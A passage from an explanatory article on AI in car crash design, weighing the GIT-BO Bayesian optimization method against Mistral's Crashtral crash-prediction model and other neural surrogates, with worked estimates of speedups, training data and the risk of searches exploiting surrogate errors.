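The design of the trial also limited how large this saving could be. Every method tested the same 200 starting designs and then 500 more, so a method that found the best design at its first step would still have used 201 tests instead of 700, about 3.5 times fewer. In a smaller comparison on five problems, the group started with only 20 designs, which raised the largest possible saving to about 25-fold, and GIT-BO again ranked first. These experiments therefore could not have shown that GIT-BO finds a good car design with a hundredth of the crash simulations.

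Running simulations in parallel could save more time than either improvement. If each simulation takes 10 hours, a company running 25 at once completes 60 a day and finishes 500 in a little over eight days. A search that waits for each result before choosing the next design takes 208 days. A company can simulate the 200 starting designs in parallel, but every method in the trial chose later designs one at a time. An engineer could simulate GIT-BO's 25 highest-scoring designs at once, but many of them might be nearly identical, and Yu and colleagues didn't test this approach.

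The time spent choosing designs matters more when evaluations are quick. The slow method in the example spends 7.2 seconds on each choice. Making those choices 100 times faster would at least double the speed of the whole search only if each evaluation took about 7 seconds or less. A tenfold gain would require evaluations of 0.72 seconds or less.

At that speed, an engineer may not need Bayesian optimization. If a fitted formula takes a hundredth of a second, a computer can test about 270,000 designs in the 46 minutes that GIT-BO takes to choose 500. For the Mazda problem, Kohira and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs in a large group. GIT-BO's speed is therefore most useful when an evaluation takes seconds or minutes, which is long enough that engineers must limit the number of tests but short enough that choosing designs takes up much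 of the total time.

### The case for the method

Wei Chen, a professor of engineering design at Northwestern University who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that it was "a creative and promising way to reduce the heavy data requirements" of design by simulation. Her comment is about running fewer simulations, the saving that matters most to a carmaker. She didn't repeat the claim of a 100-fold speedup. She also described the work as a step toward making advanced optimization more accessible.

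The trial supports her point about accessibility. Yu and colleagues used the same network and search settings for power grids, cars and a walking robot. An engineer with a new problem doesn't have to train a model or guess how many variables matter. The group has also published its code. Yu told MIT News that engineers can reuse the algorithm on many problems without starting from scratch.

The network uses the same weights for every problem, but each problem needs its own test results. Every search in the trial began with 200 new designs, and an engineer moving from one car to another would have to do the same. The vanilla method also works on new problems without special tuning.

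Fine-tuning can give the network some knowledge of a particular problem. Yu and colleagues trained TabPFN further on 1,000 extra designs from each of several problems, and GIT-BO then found better designs for all of those problems. For a car with 10-hour simulations, those 1,000 designs would take 10,000 hours to simulate, twice as long as the 500-step search. A carmaker with an archive of simulations from a similar car might avoid much of that simulation time, though the group didn't test whether training on one car helps with another.

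MIT News also reports that the speedup grows on more complicated problems, and Yu says the algorithm "really shines" as the number of variables increases. On the Ackley formula, GIT-BO gained on its rivals as variables were added. The group's published average running times compare different numbers of starting designs, not variables. With 1,000 starting designs instead of 200, GIT-BO pulled ahead of the vanilla method, but its advantage over SAASBO stayed at about fivefold, and its advantage over BAxUS shrank from 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold. The car problems have 124 to 222 variables, in the lower part of the trial's range, so any advantage that grows with the number of variables should be smaller there than at 500.

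## AI models that predict the crash itself, 2026

GIT-BO chooses which car to simulate next, but each simulation takes as long as before. The other way to speed up crash design is to train a neural network to predict what the simulator would calculate, which makes each evaluation faster. Mistral's Crashtral, announced on 3 December 2026, is one such network. It appeared too late to be the AI in the July reports.

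### What a crash simulation computes

Engineers divide a digital model of the car into small elements, mostly flat pieces of sheet metal a few millimetres across. The corners of the elements are called nodes, and the whole network is a mesh. The simulator calculates how every node moves during the crash. Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CarCrashNet*, a study from MIT and Toyota Research Institute that shares an author with GIT-BO, give the equation it solves. Rearranged, it is Newton's second law:

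acceleration = (external forces − internal forces − contact forces) / mass

The internal forces come from metal resisting bending or stretching, and the contact forces come from parts pressing against each other or the wall. The computer uses the accelerations to move every node slightly, recalculates the forces for the new shape, and repeats.

In this kind of simulation, each time step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so a 5 mm element allows steps of about a millionth of a second. A crash that lasts a tenth of a second then takes about 100,000 steps. Halving the element size quadruples the number of elements and doubles the number of steps, so the simulation takes eight times as much computation.

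Contact between parts makes a crash harder to predict. The original mesh doesn't fully show which parts will interact, because some come close to each other only during the impact (*Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, 2026). Metal also buckles, folds and fractures, and each of these events can change what happens elsewhere in the car (Dotson, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, 2026).

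According to Mistral, a full-vehicle simulation takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. The simulations behind Crashtral took less computation. Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, reports 12 million core-hours for 55,049 simulations, which is about 218 core-hours each, or two hours on 100 cores. Their meshes were coarser than a carmaker's. With ten times as many nodes, each simulation would need about 32 times as much computation, or seven hours on 1,000 cores.

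### How Crashtral works

Crashtral takes as input the undamaged mesh, the car's parts and the joints between them, the impact speed and a moment in time. It predicts how far every node has moved by that moment, and the stress and permanent deformation in each sheet-metal element. A simulator has to calculate 50,000 steps to get halfway through the crash in the example above, but Crashtral predicts that point in a single pass, so errors from earlier moments can't build up.

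Like TabPFN, Crashtral is a transformer, which compares the items in its input with each other. Comparing a million elements in pairs would take far too long, so the software groups neighbouring elements into about 10,000 patches of at most 128 elements each. The network compares every patch with every other, does the same for whole parts, and uses separate items for welds, bolts and glued joints to pass information between the patches they connect. It then predicts the movement from coarse to fine. For a steel rail, it first predicts how the rail moves as a rigid piece, then how each patch shifts and bends, and finally a small correction for every node.

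Mistral trained the network on 39,824 simulations of eight vehicles. They came from a larger set covering ten public vehicle models, run in the free simulator OpenRadioss. Every simulated car hits a flat, rigid wall head-on at 56 km/h. The network takes impact speed as an input, but it could not learn the effect of other speeds from these data.

### Accuracy and speed

The largest version of Crashtral had a displacement error of 7.1 mm on a pickup truck included in its training. *Mistral Crashtral* (Schock, 2026) gives Mistral's figures for 873 pickup crashes on three measures of how the vehicle slows down, including the occupant load criterion, which estimates the load on a belted occupant.

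| Measure | Crashtral's error | Next best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 7.1 mm | 8.5 mm |
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration | 5.65% | 7.37% |
| Change in speed | 0.36% | 0.45% |

These errors are relative to simulations, not physical crashes. The percentage error for peak deceleration is much larger than the other two, probably because a short peak is harder to predict than a total or an average.

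Predicting a single moment of the crash takes 9 seconds on one NVIDIA H200 GPU for a mesh of 20 million nodes, about the size carmakers use. But the occupant load criterion depends on how the car slows down over time, so an engineer needs a series of moments. Predicting 20 moments, one every five milliseconds for a tenth of a second, would take three minutes, which is 480 times faster than a 24-hour simulation.

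### Vehicles outside the training data

Crashtral does much worse on an unfamiliar vehicle. Its error was 106.2 mm on a pickup that was not in its training data, and fell to 16.9 mm after further training on 100 simulations of that pickup. An engineer starting on a new car would therefore need simulations of it first, though fewer than the 200 starting designs in a GIT-BO search.

The earlier training does reduce the number of simulations needed. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Crashtral needed 44 simulations to adapt to an unfamiliar truck, while a model trained on a single vehicle needed 108. For meshes ten times finer than those in its training, Crashtral needed one-eighteenth as many simulations as a network trained from scratch and reached an error of about 3 percent.

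Large carmakers already have simulations they could use to train such models. autotrade.ie's *BMW advancing use of AI in crash simulation* reports that BMW has an archive of about a petabyte, runs thousands of crash simulations a week and is working with Mistral. At 2,000 simulations a week, BMW would match the size of Crashtral's training set in 20 weeks.

Crashtral covers only frontal impacts. Mistral plans to add side and rear impacts, and to release the network's weights in January 2027. Crashtral is an early preview for now, and the carmaker Stellantis is testing it on its own crash data.

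Johannes Brandstetter, a vice president at Mistral, told Dotson that such models could cut a car's development time from three years to two. He also estimated that crash simulations take up about 30 percent of that time. Thirty percent of three years is just under 11 months, so even eliminating simulation time would save slightly less than a year.

### Other neural crash models

Crashtral's training set is far larger than those of earlier models. In 2025, *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* used 150 simulations of a bare car body, with varying thicknesses for 38 parts. Luminary, a rival of Mistral, trained its Shift-Crash model on 5,000 simulations of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*.

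Elrefaie and colleagues published 825 crash simulations of three full-vehicle models, which anyone can use to train and compare networks. They varied the impact speed from 50 to 64 km/h and the thickness of two groups of front-end parts by up to 10 percent either way. Their network, CrashSolver, processes structural groups such as the bumper and rails separately before combining them. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large errors.

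| Vehicle | Training simulations | CrashSolver | Best of three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | about 400 | 21.8 mm | 21.8 mm |
| Dodge Neon | about 200 | 32.8 mm | 33.9 mm |
| Chevrolet Silverado | 56 | 61.5 mm | 79.2 mm |

On the Yaris, the choice of network hardly mattered. On the Silverado, CrashSolver was clearly better, but its error was nearly three times as large as on the Yaris. The Silverado, a pickup, is more complicated and also had the fewest training simulations, and the results don't show how much each contributed to the larger error. These errors can't be compared directly with Crashtral's 7.1 mm, because the vehicles, speeds and amounts of training data differ.

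### Table models and physics models compared

A crash simulation can supply data for both kinds of model. The MIT and Toyota group also simulated 14,742 bumper beams, each described by seven design variables, hitting a pole. Each simulation provides a table row with results such as the peak force, and a record of how the beam deformed.

| | TabPFN v2 in GIT-BO | Crashtral |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A table of tested designs and the new design's variables | A mesh of the whole car |
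| Prediction | One result, with an uncertainty | Movement, stress and strain throughout the structure |
| Crash simulations used in training | None | 39,824 |
| Tests of a new car before use | 200 in the main trial | About 100 in Mistral's example |
| Type of test | Any with a numerical result | Frontal impact |

A physics model is more useful than a table model when an engineer decides to measure something new or add a part. If the engineer decides halfway through a project to limit how far the pedals move backward, they can calculate that distance from the movements predicted by a physics model that covers the pedals. With a table model, they have to go back to the old simulations and add a column. The engineer can also add a new bracket to the physics model's mesh, whereas the table has no variable for it. The physics model may still predict the bracket's effect badly if the training cars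 had nothing similar.

The table model can also predict side-impact results, weight or noise, whereas Crashtral can't screen designs for a side-impact requirement.

### Combining a search with a fast crash model

Engineers at Honda have demonstrated a simpler combination. In *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model-Orchestrated Workflow*, Ito, Katagiri and colleagues (2026) searched for car fronts that would injure a pedestrian's leg less. They replaced the car's detailed structure with springs and masses described by 10 variables, such as hood height. They then simulated 1,800 random designs and trained conventional regression models to predict 13 injury measures.

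A genetic algorithm used these models to test 500 designs within seconds and found 35 that were predicted to meet every limit. The original bumper failed three of the limits. The group estimates that the same search would take weeks with ordinary simulations. This search was published a month before the July reports and fits their claim of "seconds" better than GIT-BO does, but it doesn't fit the rest of their description. The "seconds" also exclude the time needed to run the 1,800 training simulations.

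Honda's models predict injury measures from a row of variables, so they are closer to a table model than to Crashtral. A search using a model of the whole structure could work like this:

1. Run 100 full simulations of the new car and train the physics model further on them.
2. Use GIT-BO to choose 700 designs, and evaluate them with the physics model.
3. Run full simulations of the best 20.
4. If the predictions were wrong, add the new simulations to the training data and search again.

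At three minutes per evaluation, the second step would take about 36 hours, including GIT-BO's own computing time. The first round would need 120 full simulations instead of 700. Another search on the same car, perhaps with a different weight target, would need only 20 more. Evaluations of a few minutes are also in the range where GIT-BO's speed is most useful.

This scheme is hypothetical. Yu and colleagues tested GIT-BO before Crashtral existed. *Mistral AI sees physics AI as next competitive edge for Korean automakers* (Jie, 2026) reports that Neil Ashton of Mistral likewise described screening thousands of designs as something manufacturers could potentially do.

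### When a search exploits the model's errors

A search picks the design with the best predicted result, but a prediction can be very good either because the design is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose the true safety scores of 1,000 designs average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The design with the highest prediction will have a predicted score of about 11.6, but its true score will average only 10.9. If the car needs 11.5 to pass, the design will appear to pass but would probably fail in a full simulation. With a million designs, the average overestimate for the top design grows from 0.7 to 1.1.

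This example assumes that the model is equally accurate for every design. In practice, its errors are likely to be larger for unusual designs, and a search can move toward those designs. Normal Bayesian optimization is partly protected because the simulator gives a true result for each chosen design. If the physics model replaces the simulator, the model's errors enter the table and nothing corrects them, so the scheme above returns to full simulations in the third step.

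A safety margin helps, but choosing its size is difficult. Ito and colleagues calculated a 95 percent range for each injury measure, such as plus or minus about 3 mm for the stretching of a knee ligament. If a design is predicted to meet each of the 13 limits by exactly that margin, and errors in both directions are equally likely, it has a 97.5 percent chance of meeting any one limit. If the errors are also independent, it has only a 72 percent chance of meeting them all. The ranges also may not apply to designs that a search has picked, because those may differ from the random designs used to calculate the ranges.

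Prediction errors also matter more when designs are similar. An error of 7 mm hardly matters when one car's footwell is pushed in 50 mm further than another's, but near the end of a search, the best designs may differ by only 2 or 3 mm. The model can still rank them correctly if it makes nearly the same error on similar designs, but average errors don't show whether it does. Until someone tests this, a physics model is safer for rejecting poor designs than for choosing the best one.

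### Why physical tests remain

An AI model that reproduced the simulator perfectly would also reproduce its errors. When Elrefaie and colleagues compared a detailed OpenRadioss simulation with published physical tests, it overestimated the peak force on the wall by about 14.6 percent and underestimated the force's duration by about 19.6 percent. The simulation agreed much better with LS-DYNA, the standard commercial simulator, differing by 7.2 percent in peak force.

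Physical tests are slow and expensive. Elrefaie and colleagues cite a 2010 statement by Toyota that it ran more than 1,600 a year, each costing about $30,000 and taking 11 working days to plan and carry out. They also cite a recent BMW process in which officially recognised simulations can replace some of the physical tests needed for approval. Crashtral's predictions can't yet replace those tests, and Mistral recommends both detailed simulations and physical tests for the most promising designs.
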